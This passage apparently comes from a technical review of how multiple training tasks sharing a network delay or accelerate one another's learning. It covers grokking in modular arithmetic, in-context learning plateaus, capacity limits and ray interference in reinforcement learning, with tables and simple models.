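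Gu and colleagues explain the threshold much as Huang and colleagues do. A model with limited capacity minimizes its loss by storing the information that reduces loss most per unit of capacity, so it learns more detail about web text instead of facts that appear too rarely. In their tests, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the data. As a remedy, they kept only half of the biographies, so that each appeared more often while the total share stayed at 30%, and accuracy rose to 37%. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero. The model therefore had enough capacity for many biographies but had seen each one too few times to learn it.

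A lack of capacity can also block a new task when the old one was learned first. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in their predictions on English. This is close to the arm in which A is already solved and stays in training. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish, but its English got severely worse. With a strong penalty, smaller models and those with very long English training failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the Spanish data, while models with spare capacity learned Spanish and kept their English. Protecting A (English) thus blocked B (Spanish) only when the model had little spare capacity, although failure within 100 passes doesn't prove that the block was permanent.

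The threshold in the linear theory is probably less sharp in real models. A linear encoder of width N can hold at most N features, but language models may store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions superposition as a rival explanation for the benefits of size. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several that may all be true, alongside limits on what small models can represent and how efficiently they use data. They did not test the largest language models or models trained far longer than usual, and their injected tasks occurred about as often as tasks that OLMo learns naturally.

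Unfinished common tasks should therefore delay a rare task without excluding it if the rare task's features are worth more than the weakest features the trunk would otherwise hold. If they are worth less, the network won't learn the task however long it trains, unless the task becomes more frequent or the trunk wider. Close to the boundary, a very long delay looks the same as exclusion in a single run. If learning time grows faster than one over the frequency across runs at different frequencies, that suggests the boundary is near.

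## Modular arithmetic tasks that generalise at nearly the same time

A network can also learn one task late when all tasks are equally common and the trunk has enough capacity for them. The best-documented case involves arithmetic modulo 97, where 60 + 50 is 13. Small transformers often grok such tasks, meaning they generalise long after fitting the training data. The plateau here is therefore in accuracy on unseen examples, and onset is the point where that accuracy reaches 90%.

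For *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, with a shared trunk and a separate head for each task. The input was a pair of numbers from 0 to 96, and half of the 9,409 possible pairs served as training examples. Other networks had a third task, the sum of squares x² + y². Xu also varied the *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The table shows average onsets over three random seeds, with the three-task averages calculated from Xu's individual runs.

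| Weight decay | Addition (two tasks) | Multiplication (two tasks) | Addition (three tasks) | Multiplication (three tasks) | Sum of squares (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,100 | 21,100 | 15,300 | 18,400 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 16,200 | 26,300 | 25,000 | 25,800 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 28,300 | 54,500 | 53,900 | 54,600 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 45,100 | 82,200 | 78,500 | 81,800 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 98,800 | 179,900 | 177,900 | 181,400 |

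Without weight decay, no network generalised on any task.

With two tasks, the average gap between the onsets was never more than about 1.5% of the training time. Onsets varied far more between seeds, from 9,700 to 16,100 steps at weight decay 1.0, but the two tasks stayed close together within each run.

Xu reports that multiplication generalised 100 to 400 steps before addition, except in one run at weight decay 0.1, where addition led by 100 steps. That lead is too small to produce addition's average lead of 866 steps at that setting, so the order there is uncertain.

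The gaps were wider and less regular with three tasks. In one run at weight decay 1.0, multiplication generalised at step 17,900, the sum of squares at 24,800 and addition at 30,500. In another run at that setting, all three generalised within 1,600 steps of one another, and in one run at 0.3 they did so at the same recorded step. Only 6 of the 15 runs strictly follow the order Xu gives, which is multiplication, sum of squares, addition, though multiplication was first or tied for first in 14. When Xu repeated the run with the widest gap, using the same seed, addition generalised at step 25,600 instead of 30,500, so a difference of several thousand steps can be partly chance.

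### Later together than alone

These onsets alone don't show a delay, but the paper also includes single-task runs at weight decay 1.0, in which addition generalised after 2,500 to 3,100 steps and multiplication after 2,600 to 3,000. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes single-task runs with the same trunk, optimiser, batch size, data split and threshold. Onsets in those runs averaged about 2,900 steps for addition and 2,600 for multiplication.

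Training the tasks together therefore delayed each by more than 10,000 steps, or roughly fivefold. The single-task runs weren't designed as a control for the joint ones, but small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a large gap. There is no comparable baseline at weaker weight decay, because Xu's single-task runs at 0.1 used a much lower learning rate and a third layer.

A second comparison is between the two-task networks and the three-task networks, which differ only in adding the sum of squares. At weight decays from 0.1 to 0.5, addition and multiplication took 1.5 to 1.9 times as many steps to generalise with the third task as without it, a difference much larger than the spread between seeds. At a weight decay of 1.0, the ranges overlap, and a separate set of three-task runs averaged only about 12,100 steps, so the third task may not have caused a delay there.

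Each task delayed the others while it was on its own plateau. But Xu ran only two of the four training arms, B alone and B with A, so the cause of the delays is still unknown.

Sharing the updates is probably not enough to explain the delay. In the Resource model of Liu and colleagues, two equally common skills each take about twice as long together as alone, not five times. The tasks may need conflicting features, or the second task may add more answers to memorise, so that weight decay takes longer to remove the memorised solution. If extra memorisation is the cause, a second head trained on random answers should cause a similar delay. The arm with an unrelated task would test this.

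### One path with several thresholds

Xu's own explanation concerns the query and key matrices, the weights that determine the trunk's attention maps. Xu tracked how far one direction dominates the query matrix and how much the product of the two matrices depends on the order of multiplication. Early in training, no direction dominates and the dependence on order grows. Then one direction comes to dominate, and the dependence on order peaks and collapses.

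In the run with the widest gap, the peak came at step 17,600, just before the network began to generalise on multiplication. It began to generalise on the sum of squares during the collapse that followed, and on addition near the end of the collapse. Xu concludes that the shared trunk moves along one path and each task becomes solvable at a certain point on it, so the tasks don't need separate transitions.

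A shared trunk can follow only one path, and every task's onset must fall somewhere along it, so the existence of a single path is no evidence for the reading that tasks generalise at different thresholds along it. This reading resembles the account in which both tasks wait for the same change in the trunk. If that were the whole explanation, removing a task should make little difference to the others, but here it made them generalise thousands of steps earlier. So if there is one path with several thresholds, extra tasks must also slow the trunk's progress along it.

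Xu also interfered with the trunk directly, by finding the few directions in which the weights changed most during training and then removing part of every gradient that lay outside them. The table shows the effect in one seed with two tasks.

| Share removed | Addition onset | Multiplication onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,100 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 18,100 |
| 5% | 37,000 | 36,800 |
| 7% | 42,600 | 42,400 |
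| 10% to 25% | Never | Never |
| 50% | 36,900 | 36,800 |

In a related experiment, projecting onto random directions had no effect. The two tasks thus depend on parts of the gradient that contribute little to the total weight change, and removing those parts affects both tasks almost identically. This is better evidence of a common cause than matching onsets, though a slowdown that affected two separate processes equally would produce the same result.

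### Gradients that mostly agree

At weight decay 1.0, the cosine between the gradients for addition and multiplication ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. Gradients for the same task on two different batches had a cosine of only about 0.8, so noise probably lowers the measured agreement between tasks. At weight decay 0.5, the cosine between tasks fell to between −0.17 and 0.18, which Xu takes as a sign of competition for capacity.

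The fivefold delay therefore appears at a setting where the gradients agree. This is possible partly because the gradients come from the training loss, while the delay is in accuracy on unseen examples. An update can improve the memorised answers to both tasks without bringing either closer to generalising, so a positive cosine between the gradients does not rule out a gating delay when the tasks grok.

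Xu also found that the weights of the task heads were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.01 and 0.008 in a three-task network, and takes this to mean that the tasks use separate directions. However, with 97 × 128 weights per head, chance would typically give a cosine of about ±0.009. The cosine could also be close to zero if both heads used the same trunk directions but matched them to different answers. For example, shuffling the rows of the addition head would give a head nearly orthogonal to the original.

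There is some evidence that the tasks share features. For modular addition, these features are waves of different frequencies, as in the OLMo models. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) nudged a network's weights along the main directions of training and recorded which inputs the nudge affected most. For addition, the pattern was strongest at a frequency of about 26. For the sum of squares, 9% of the pattern was at that frequency when the network trained on this task alone, and 20% when it also learned addition and multiplication. Xu attributes the increase to reuse, since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. Even with this reuse, the sum of squares took longer to learn alongside the other two tasks, at least 13,000 steps compared with at most about 2,500 alone at the same weight decay.

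The experiments of Sager and colleagues suggested that addition shares features with subtraction but not with multiplication. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on one task, then froze its embeddings and trained the remaining layers on another. Addition embeddings helped the model learn subtraction, and subtraction embeddings helped it learn addition. Multiplication embeddings hindered both tasks, and addition and subtraction embeddings hindered multiplication, even with 90% of the pairs available for training. The model still generalised on all three tasks with frozen random embeddings, so features learned for the wrong task were worse than random ones.

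Freezing the features constrains them more than training on a second task would. Furuta and colleagues found that 30% of the pairs was enough for a network to learn addition, subtraction or multiplication alone. A network trained on all three together could learn them, but it needed more of the pairs. Multiplication improved more slowly than the other two, whereas Xu's networks usually learned it first. Other combinations of tasks helped. For example, training on x² + y² and (x + y)² improved generalisation on x² + xy + y², which is hard to learn by itself.

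### Directions that the summed update hides

If one task holds a direction that another needs, the combined update may be the wrong place to look for it. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, trained a shared trunk on addition, subtraction, multiplication and the sum of squares. Xu then compared two ways of finding the directions in which training forms features:

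- Take the actual changes to the attention weights over 20 successive checkpoints and find their three main directions.
- Compute each task's gradient separately at those checkpoints and find the three main directions for each task.

Xu tested each direction by moving the attention weights slightly along it and measuring how much this changed the way the network's score for the correct answer depends on its input. Directions from the combined updates changed this dependence 0.1 to 0.9 times as much as random directions did. Directions from the separate gradients changed it about 20 to 45 times as much as random directions by the end of training.

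As Xu points out, part of that effect is built in because the gradient and the measured quantity come from the same derivatives. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the updates both combine the tasks and include AdamW's momentum, rescaling and weight decay. Even in single-task networks, switching from updates to gradients raised the measure by 30 to 100 times. Cancellation between tasks may therefore explain only a small part of the difference, especially since the gradients in the two-task networks mostly agreed.

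Still, the result supports recording each task's gradient separately, as the w and v model also suggested.

A task may not need the directions that reveal its features. On addition alone, removing the three main gradient directions from the attention layers' training barely changed the average onset (measured at 98% accuracy in this experiment), which went from 3,358 steps to 3,300. Restricting the attention layers to those three directions cut the onset to 1,525 steps, but restricting them to three random directions, redrawn at every step, cut it to 1,425. The network can evidently form the features in many ways. If that is also true with several tasks, one task could occupy a direction without delaying another.

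### Timing under an injected structure

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Gunner Howe changed what the trunk has to represent. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with a second loss that pulls together the hidden activations of examples in the same group and pushes apart those of examples in different groups. Howe varied the groups but kept the form of the loss the same.

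One version grouped examples with the same sum, which is the structure addition requires. Another grouped examples with the same difference, which suits subtraction rather than addition, though both tasks use the same kind of waves. A third grouped examples at random, so the network could only memorise the groups.

Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, added two more groupings. One grouped pairs whose first numbers fell in the same block of ten and whose second numbers also shared a block, a regular pattern that waves don't represent well. The other matched each example with its reverse, such as (3, 8) with (8, 3), without using the answers.

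| Groups in the second loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| No second loss | 10 of 10 | Median 19,950 epochs |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | From 2.75 times faster to stalled |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | About 1.25 times as long |
| Same blocks of ten | 1 of 15 | Beyond the limit |
| Random | 0 of 20 | Beyond the limit |
| Reversed pairs | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |

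Adding a second loss with the correct structure could make generalisation start earlier or later. At full strength, the median run was 1.25 times faster than a run with the same seed and no second loss, and the fastest took 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500. But two of ten seeds stalled at full strength, four at an intermediate strength, and two at the lowest. Some stalled runs were still improving slowly, and one had reached 28% accuracy on unseen examples by the training limit.

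Howe attributes the stalls to a side effect of the second loss, which raised the overall size of the weights from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Large weights slow grokking. To check whether size alone explained the results, Howe trained 15 networks without the second loss but forced their weights to follow the same sizes. None generalised. The correct structure therefore allowed networks to generalise at weight sizes that otherwise prevented it.

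Holding the size of the weights at 45 removed the stalls, and the median run became 8.6 times faster than the baseline. But in the follow-up, networks without the second loss were just as fast at that size, so the speed-up can't be attributed to the structure. The structure helped when the weights were larger. Each increase of 10 in their size slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold, but slowed training with the correct structure only 1.22-fold.

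The second loss had most of its effect early in training. When Howe applied the same-sum grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the baseline speed. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) gives a compatible explanation, in which the delay on tasks like modular addition is the time the network takes to find the right subspace for its representation.

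### From a second loss to a second task

Howe's second loss resembles a second task, because it has its own small projection layer, much like a head, and sends its own gradient into the trunk. With this loss as task A, the experiments compare training on B alone with training on B alongside several versions of A. They provide causal evidence, which matching onsets do not, that the features A requires can determine when, or whether, the network learns B. They also suggest that subtraction should delay addition less than multiplication does, which fits the results with frozen embeddings.

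A real second task probably has a weaker effect than the grouping loss, which shapes the trunk's whole final representation, whereas a task head can use only part of it. Random groups blocked addition completely within the time limit, but all of Xu's two-task networks with weight decay eventually generalised. Weight size may also matter less in Xu's networks, because they normalise their activations and Howe's main networks don't.

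The experiments also don't show that A delays B because A is unsolved. Howe didn't measure when the network satisfied the harmful groupings, and left them in place throughout training. A grouping could block addition because the network hasn't yet learned to satisfy it, or because the features that satisfy it leave no room for those that addition needs. Removing the random or block-of-ten groups at several points, before and after the network has satisfied them, would help separate these explanations. If only the unfinished learning matters, addition should recover as soon as the network satisfies the grouping, even if the second loss remains.

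## In-context learning tasks that shorten each other's plateaus

In Xu's networks, adding a second arithmetic task delayed learning of the first by thousands of steps. The same comparison gives the opposite result for *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For instance, given "2 → 4, 5 → 10, 7 →", a model that can learn in context continues with 14. Transformers trained on such tasks usually go through a long plateau before learning them. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* that a network leaves this plateau much sooner when it trains on several of these tasks at once. Their results are the strongest evidence that tasks sharing a trunk don't always delay each other.

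### Six tasks, alone and together

Each training sequence contains 120 inputs, and each input is followed by the value that a hidden function gives for it. The function changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. A task is a family of such functions:

- In linear regression, the function is a weighted sum of ten input numbers. The sparse version uses only three of the ten.
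- In quadratic regression, it is a weighted sum of products of two inputs.
- In LeakyReLU regression, it is a weighted sum that is halved when negative.
- In the two sparse parity tasks, the inputs are +1 or −1 and the function multiplies the entries at two or three hidden positions.

Kim and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on different combinations of the six tasks. They scaled each task's loss to be about 1 on the plateau and counted the task as having escaped when its loss, averaged over 100 steps, fell below 0.8. The table shows the number of steps to escape, averaged over three random seeds and the combinations that include the task.

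| Task | Alone | With one other | With two others | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, two positions | Over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 6,600 | 2,300 |
| Sparse parity, three positions | Over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Sparse linear regression | 33,800 | 17,500 | 5,300 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 5,100 | 2,400 |
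| LeakyReLU regression | 9,700 | 3,700 | 2,300 | 1,900 |

The gating delay is therefore negative for every task, even though the other tasks took up most of the training data. The batch size stayed at 64 sequences, so with six tasks, each had only about 11 per step. Linear regression left its plateau after about 20,000 of its own sequences, compared with about 2.3 million when the network trained on it alone.

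The size of the speed-up is less certain for the regression tasks, because their plateaus vary in length when networks train on them alone. One network in a later experiment had left the plateau on sparse linear regression by step 7,000, far earlier than the average of 33,800. In another test, one task supplied half the data and four others an eighth each, and linear regression left its plateau only slightly sooner in this mixture (2,000 steps) than alone (2,800). The evidence is firmer for the parity tasks. Networks trained on them alone never left the plateau in either experiment, but those trained on the uneven mixture left it within about 3,000 steps.

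The effect also appeared in two architectures that do not rely on attention, and in a task with real words. A transformer trained to infer which of four words to select stayed on its plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Training it to choose between two words as well shortened the plateau to 3,200 steps.

### What the tasks have in common

During the plateau, the network recognises which family a sequence comes from but has not yet learned to use the examples to identify the particular function. It gives the best answer possible without knowing the function, which yields about 55% accuracy on two-position parity. Kim and colleagues suggest that all the tasks need some common mechanism for identifying the function, and that the difficulty of learning it causes the plateau.

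A network that had just left one task's plateau had a shorter plateau on the next, which supports this idea. The experiment resembles the training arm with A already solved, except that A was no longer in the training data. A change in the trunk that many tasks can cause explains the result better than A being a prerequisite. If A were a prerequisite, the other task would also be learned late alone and early after A, but several different partners can rescue the parity tasks, so no single partner is a prerequisite for them.

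Nobody has identified that change. An induction head is an obvious candidate, because it looks up earlier examples in the input. Kim and colleagues tested this by training networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves exactly, but the networks' plateaus on the other tasks were not significantly shorter. The common machinery must therefore include something else, and earlier training does not help unless the network learns it.

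The remaining question is why several tasks would teach the common part faster than one. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer network with 15 outputs, each a different weighted combination of the same ten features. In one version, they drew each output's weights around a different centre, and in the other they used the same centre for every output, which made the targets more alike. The plateau was much shorter with different centres, even though the model involves no sequences or in-context learning.

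A calculation from this set-up suggests a reason. If the signal for a combination of features is the average squared weight that the outputs place on it, the total signal is about 20 in both versions. With a common centre, one combination receives about 11 and the other nine about 1 each, whereas with different centres all ten receive about 2 each. Diversity roughly doubles the signal for the parts of the trunk that would otherwise have the least. The calculation is only a guide, because the actual split is rougher with only 15 outputs and the features pass through a nonlinear function.

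### Shared directions first, private directions afterwards

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derive a speed-up from a different cause. They analyse a one-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention, trained on linear regression tasks. Each task's hidden weights vary only along certain directions. Two tasks share some of these directions, and each also has some of its own.

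Let λ measure how far the network has learned a direction, σ the strength of that direction in the data, and c a single output weight that scales every direction. Then

τ dλ/dt = σcλ(1 − cλ²).

The plateau arises because c and λ both start small and neither can grow without the other. Halving both starting values doubles the length of the plateau, whereas in the w and v model it adds only a fixed amount of time.

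A shared direction occurs in the examples of both tasks, so it has twice the strength of a private one. Early in training, a private λ grows as the square root of a shared λ, so when the shared directions have grown a hundredfold, the private ones have grown tenfold. The shared directions therefore finish first. By then they have also raised c, which lets the private directions grow quickly.

This example has 12 directions, of which 4 are shared and 4 are private to each task. The times below come from the formulas of Kwon and colleagues, with a starting size of 0.001 and the balanced starting weights that the formulas assume. A private direction counts as learned at 90%.

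| Training data | Shared directions learned | Private directions learned |
|---|---|---|
| One broad task that uses all 12 directions | 3,460τ | No separate stage |
| Two tasks, each with half the examples | 2,930τ | Up to 45τ later |
| One of the two tasks alone | 2,830τ | No separate stage |
| Two tasks, each with its full number of examples | 1,460τ | Up to 23τ later |

Kwon and colleagues compare the first two rows. Splitting the broad task into two overlapping ones makes learning start about 15% sooner, even though the private directions finish after the shared ones. The largest possible reduction in that starting time is about 17%. The formulas for the joint case use an approximation, but they closely matched simulations.

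For a gating delay, however, the relevant baseline is training on one of the two tasks alone. Joint training is slightly slower than this baseline when each task gets half as many examples, because the shared directions are no stronger and the private ones are half as strong. If each task keeps its full number of examples, joint training takes about half as long as the baseline. Whether joint training delays learning in this model therefore depends on how many examples of each task are in the batch.

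That is also why the model cannot explain the results of Kim and colleagues. They kept the batch size fixed, for which the model predicts a small delay, yet some plateaus became more than ten times shorter. The two explanations also differ in how diversity affects the signal. Diversity spreads the signal more evenly over the features in the two-layer network, but concentrates it on the shared directions in the linear attention model.

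The derivation is better evidence for the order of learning than for a delay. Kwon and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on linear regression together with a version in which five of the ten inputs had no effect. The loss on the reduced version fell first, and the loss on full regression fell shortly afterwards. This order does not show a delay unless we also know when the loss on full regression falls if the model is trained on that task alone. It would also help to track the shared and private directions separately, because a related task could cause the model to learn the shared part of B earlier and the private part later. A single onset time for B would mix these two effects.

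### Learning with fewer parameters

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a task can reduce the capacity another task requires, although an extra task would normally be expected to use up capacity in a narrow trunk. Its small transformers solved nested expressions, such as the maximum of 3 and the minimum of 7, 4 and 9, by writing out each step. For each mixture of operations, the researchers looked for the smallest network that reached 80% of the accuracy of the largest ones.

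Addition modulo n was among the hardest operations to learn alone. When the networks also trained on multiplication, the smallest successful network had about 3.6 times fewer parameters, averaged over moduli that are not prime. In a simpler experiment with early stopping, networks that trained on 900 additions reached about 50% accuracy on unseen ones. When they also trained on the maximum and the median of the same 900 inputs, their accuracy on unseen additions rose to 100%.

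These experiments mainly measure size, but one measures timing. A network trained on maximum, median and addition modulo 26 converged in half as many steps as one trained on addition alone. It learned the maximum first, then the median, then addition. Its number embeddings became orderly, with odd and even numbers separated, before its accuracy on addition rose. The network trained only on addition developed no such order and spent long stretches on plateaus.

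A transfer experiment supports a causal role for these embeddings. The researchers trained networks on maximum and median, then gradually replaced these tasks with addition. Networks seven times smaller than the usual minimum learned addition almost as soon as it appeared. They forgot the first two tasks but kept the orderly embeddings. A network of that size can therefore hold a good solution to addition, though it fails to find one when trained from scratch. The experiment does not show that it could hold all three solutions at once.

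### A strategy that helps another and then displaces it

The same two circuits can also both help and compete with each other. Singh and colleagues studied transformers whose input contains two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character from the same class as one of them. The network can copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning. In the rival strategy, the network has memorized the third character's label and looks for that label in the input.

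The strategies give different answers when the two labels are swapped, so the researchers swapped them to see which strategy was dominant. In-context learning was dominant after about 3 million training sequences. The strategies coexisted until about 20 million, when the other strategy completely replaced in-context learning.

The change took place in the lower layer. When Singh and colleagues replaced the upper layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network's behaviour after the first plateau stayed almost the same. When they fixed the lower layer at its state from a given point in training, the balance between the strategies stopped changing from that point on.

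They also prevented the lower heads from attending to the previous token, which blocks in-context learning. The rival strategy still appeared at about the same time, which indicates that it did not need in-context learning and was not delayed much by it. The rival strategy did help in-context learning, since upper-layer weights learned with it enabled networks that had been stuck to learn in context.

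Their minimal model has four vectors. Vectors b and c stand for the upper layer, which both strategies use. Vectors a and d stand for what the lower layer must do for in-context learning and for the rival. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²,

where the starred vectors are the targets and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The first two factors are multiplied because the strategies are alternatives, so success with either one lowers the loss. The constant μ gives the rival an advantage at the end of training, because in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero. The last term penalises the network for keeping a and d together.

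Singh and colleagues gave vector d 160 entries and vector a only 20, which makes d slower to learn. In the simulation, a, b and c come close to their targets first. Then d approaches its target, with b and c already near theirs, and the penalty drives a back to zero. Just before that, the rival's loss rises briefly as in-context learning nears completion. The researchers found the same small rise in the real transformer, although they do not fully understand it.

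With μ set to zero, a stays in place and the rival never takes over. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the rival. Singh and colleagues made it as accurate by training on sequences in which the matching character was the identical image rather than another drawing from the same class. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

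For two separate tasks, the losses would be added instead of multiplied, so keeping a would still lower the loss after the network had learned d. Sharing b and c would still help, and only the last term could make one task delay the other. In this model, a gating delay therefore requires the two tasks to compete for the part of the network they do not share successfully, and the shared part counteracts the delay.

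### When a shared trunk shortens the plateau

Sharing helps if the tasks need the common directions to encode the same thing. In the w and v model, changing the sign of B's target turned a delay into a speed-up. In the arithmetic experiments of Both and colleagues, training on an operation that alternately adds and subtracts did not help the network learn addition. The two operations look alike, but each led to a different arrangement of the numbers. Training on multiplication can help because it leads the network to group numbers by their remainders after division by the factors of the modulus, and addition can use the same groups. It did not help when the modulus was prime, because a prime has no smaller factors.

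Xu's modulus, 97, is prime, so the long delays between addition and multiplication in those networks fit this pattern, though smallest successful size and onset are different measures.

Training tasks together can also hinder learning. The researchers shuffled the answers in the addition table so that they no longer related to the order of the numbers. Networks could learn the shuffled table alone, but not together with maximum and median. The embeddings that had made real addition easier to learn now made the shuffled table harder to learn.

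Agreement between tasks doesn't shorten a plateau if the shared part is easy and something else causes the plateau. Kim and colleagues combined quadratic regression with a task of predicting strings from randomly generated grammars. Quadratic regression left its plateau sooner, but the string task did not, presumably because it has a separate bottleneck that learning regression doesn't remove. The number of tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how much training them together helps. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) likewise found that successful transfer depended on which tasks a transformer had learned together. It also notes that adding tasks changes how much practice each one gets.

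The trunk also needs room for features the tasks do not share. In the model of Kwon and colleagues, every private direction has its own place, so it can grow as soon as the shared ones have raised c. In the narrow linear networks of Huang and colleagues, a private feature would first have to displace a more useful one. In such a network, the other tasks could help a task leave its first plateau early but then make it stall at a later one. Training the same related tasks at several widths and measuring their shared and private parts separately would test this prediction.

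## Reinforcement learning in which easy problems hold back hard ones

In most of the experiments so far, the training examples did not depend on the network's performance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It attempts a problem, receives a reward if the attempt succeeds, and updates its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. A skill that the model almost never performs correctly earns almost no reward, so it produces almost no learning signal. If training on another task lowers that skill's success rate, it also weakens the signal that could restore the skill.

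*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) named and analysed one way this feedback can create plateaus. Ray interference requires that the parts of the objective interfere negatively through shared weights, and that each part's learning speed depend on how well the model already performs that part.

### Two contexts and one shared weight

Schaul and colleagues derive the effect in a problem with two contexts and two actions. The model receives a context, picks an action, and gets a reward of 1 if the action matches the context. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of picking the right action in each context. The model has one private weight for each context and a shared weight that sets a preference for action 1 over action 2. Learning context 1 raises the shared weight and learning context 2 lowers it, so the cosine between the gradients of J₁ and J₂ is always −1/2. The tasks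 are still compatible, because the private weights can solve both.

Write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Following the average gradient gives

dJ₁/dt = a(2a − b)

dJ₂/dt = b(2b − a).

Performance on context 2 declines whenever a is more than twice b. Schaul and colleagues call this a *winner-take-all* region because only one part of the objective improves there. A starting point that is close to zero on both contexts, in a random direction, has about a 59% chance of being in such a region.

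Both rates are zero at the four corners, where each context is either fully learned or fully failed. The corner with both learned is stable. The two corners with only one learned are *saddle points*, which attract the model along some directions and repel it along others. A model that improves on one context while getting worse on the other approaches a saddle point and slows down, which produces the plateau.

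The trajectory below is calculated from these equations and does not appear in the paper. Context 1 is task A, which starts at 15% success, and context 2 is task B, which starts at 5%.

| Time | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 8.5 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 18 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 96 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 173 | 99.1% | 5% |
| 190 | 95% | 80% |

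B's success rate falls from 5% to about an eighth of that and doesn't return to 5% until time 173. B then needs only 17 more units of time to reach 80%. Trained alone from 5%, B would reach 80% at time 15.7, so the gating delay is about 174. A is at 99% at time 173, so the 17 units are also how long B takes from 5% when A is already solved, which is close to its time alone.

The delay depends on how unevenly the two tasks start. If both start at 10%, keeping the total the same, neither suppresses the other and both reach 80% at time 20. Schaul and colleagues found that half of the trajectories with this starting total hit a plateau flat enough to slow learning about tenfold.

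In this model, the task that causes the delay is the one making progress. A's push on B is proportional to a, which is largest when A's success rate is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. A task stuck near 0% success would therefore hardly affect B. This differs from the w and v model, in which A's gradient stays large while A is on its plateau.

B's plateau also outlasts A's learning, because B has lost most of its own signal. Even if A were removed at time 54, B would need about 84 units to reach 80%, more than five times as long as at the start.

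### Removing either condition

Supervised training on the same two contexts still produces interference, with a cosine of −1/2, but the learning signal no longer depends on performance. The model sees the right action every time, so even a task with a low success rate has a strong signal. The saddle points and plateaus disappear. By the same kind of calculation, B takes 7.7 units to reach 80% alongside A and 4.1 alone. Training alongside A therefore less than doubles the time B needs, compared with a 12-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

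Schaul and colleagues also removed each condition in simulation. They ended the interference by using separate networks for the two contexts, or a model without the shared preference. They ended the dependence on performance by choosing actions at random during training. Removing either condition eliminated the very flat plateaus.

Their general argument covers any objective in which the gradient of each part is a direction multiplied by a factor f(J) that depends only on that part's performance. A saddle point exists if f is zero when performance is zero. In this problem, a model that learns from its own actions meets this condition because f(J) = J(1 − J), but supervised learning does not, because f(J) = 1 − J. Choosing even 10% of actions at random keeps f above zero, since the model then sometimes tries the right action by accident.

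With more tasks, the plateaus form a series. In simulations with eight contexts and eight actions, the model typically learned about three contexts before its first plateau and then learned most of the rest one at a time. Each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The last contexts have been suppressed for the longest, so they start from the lowest success rates. Progress on them may also disturb the contexts already learned, whose gradients then undo part of that progress.

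These results come from a deliberately small problem. Schaul and colleagues suggest that plateaus in Atari games may have the same cause, but note that some multi-task reinforcement-learning systems seem to have no visible plateaus. They advise looking at individual runs, because averaging can hide a plateau.

### A hard maths problem with three kinds of company

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, here up to eight. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, and the update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes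 nothing to the update.

The chance that a group of attempts contains a success depends strongly on the model's success rate. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about one in 13 groups of eight contains at least one success. If interference lowers the success rate to 0.1%, only about one in 125 does.

In their smallest experiment, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one of two similarly easy problems. One easy problem was closely related to the hard problem, as measured by text similarity, and the other was the least related.

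- Alone, the hard problem often earned no reward until one attempt happened to succeed. Its success rate then rose quickly.
- With the unrelated easy problem, reward on the easy problem rose quickly while reward on the hard one stagnated. The model learned the hard problem much later than it did alone.
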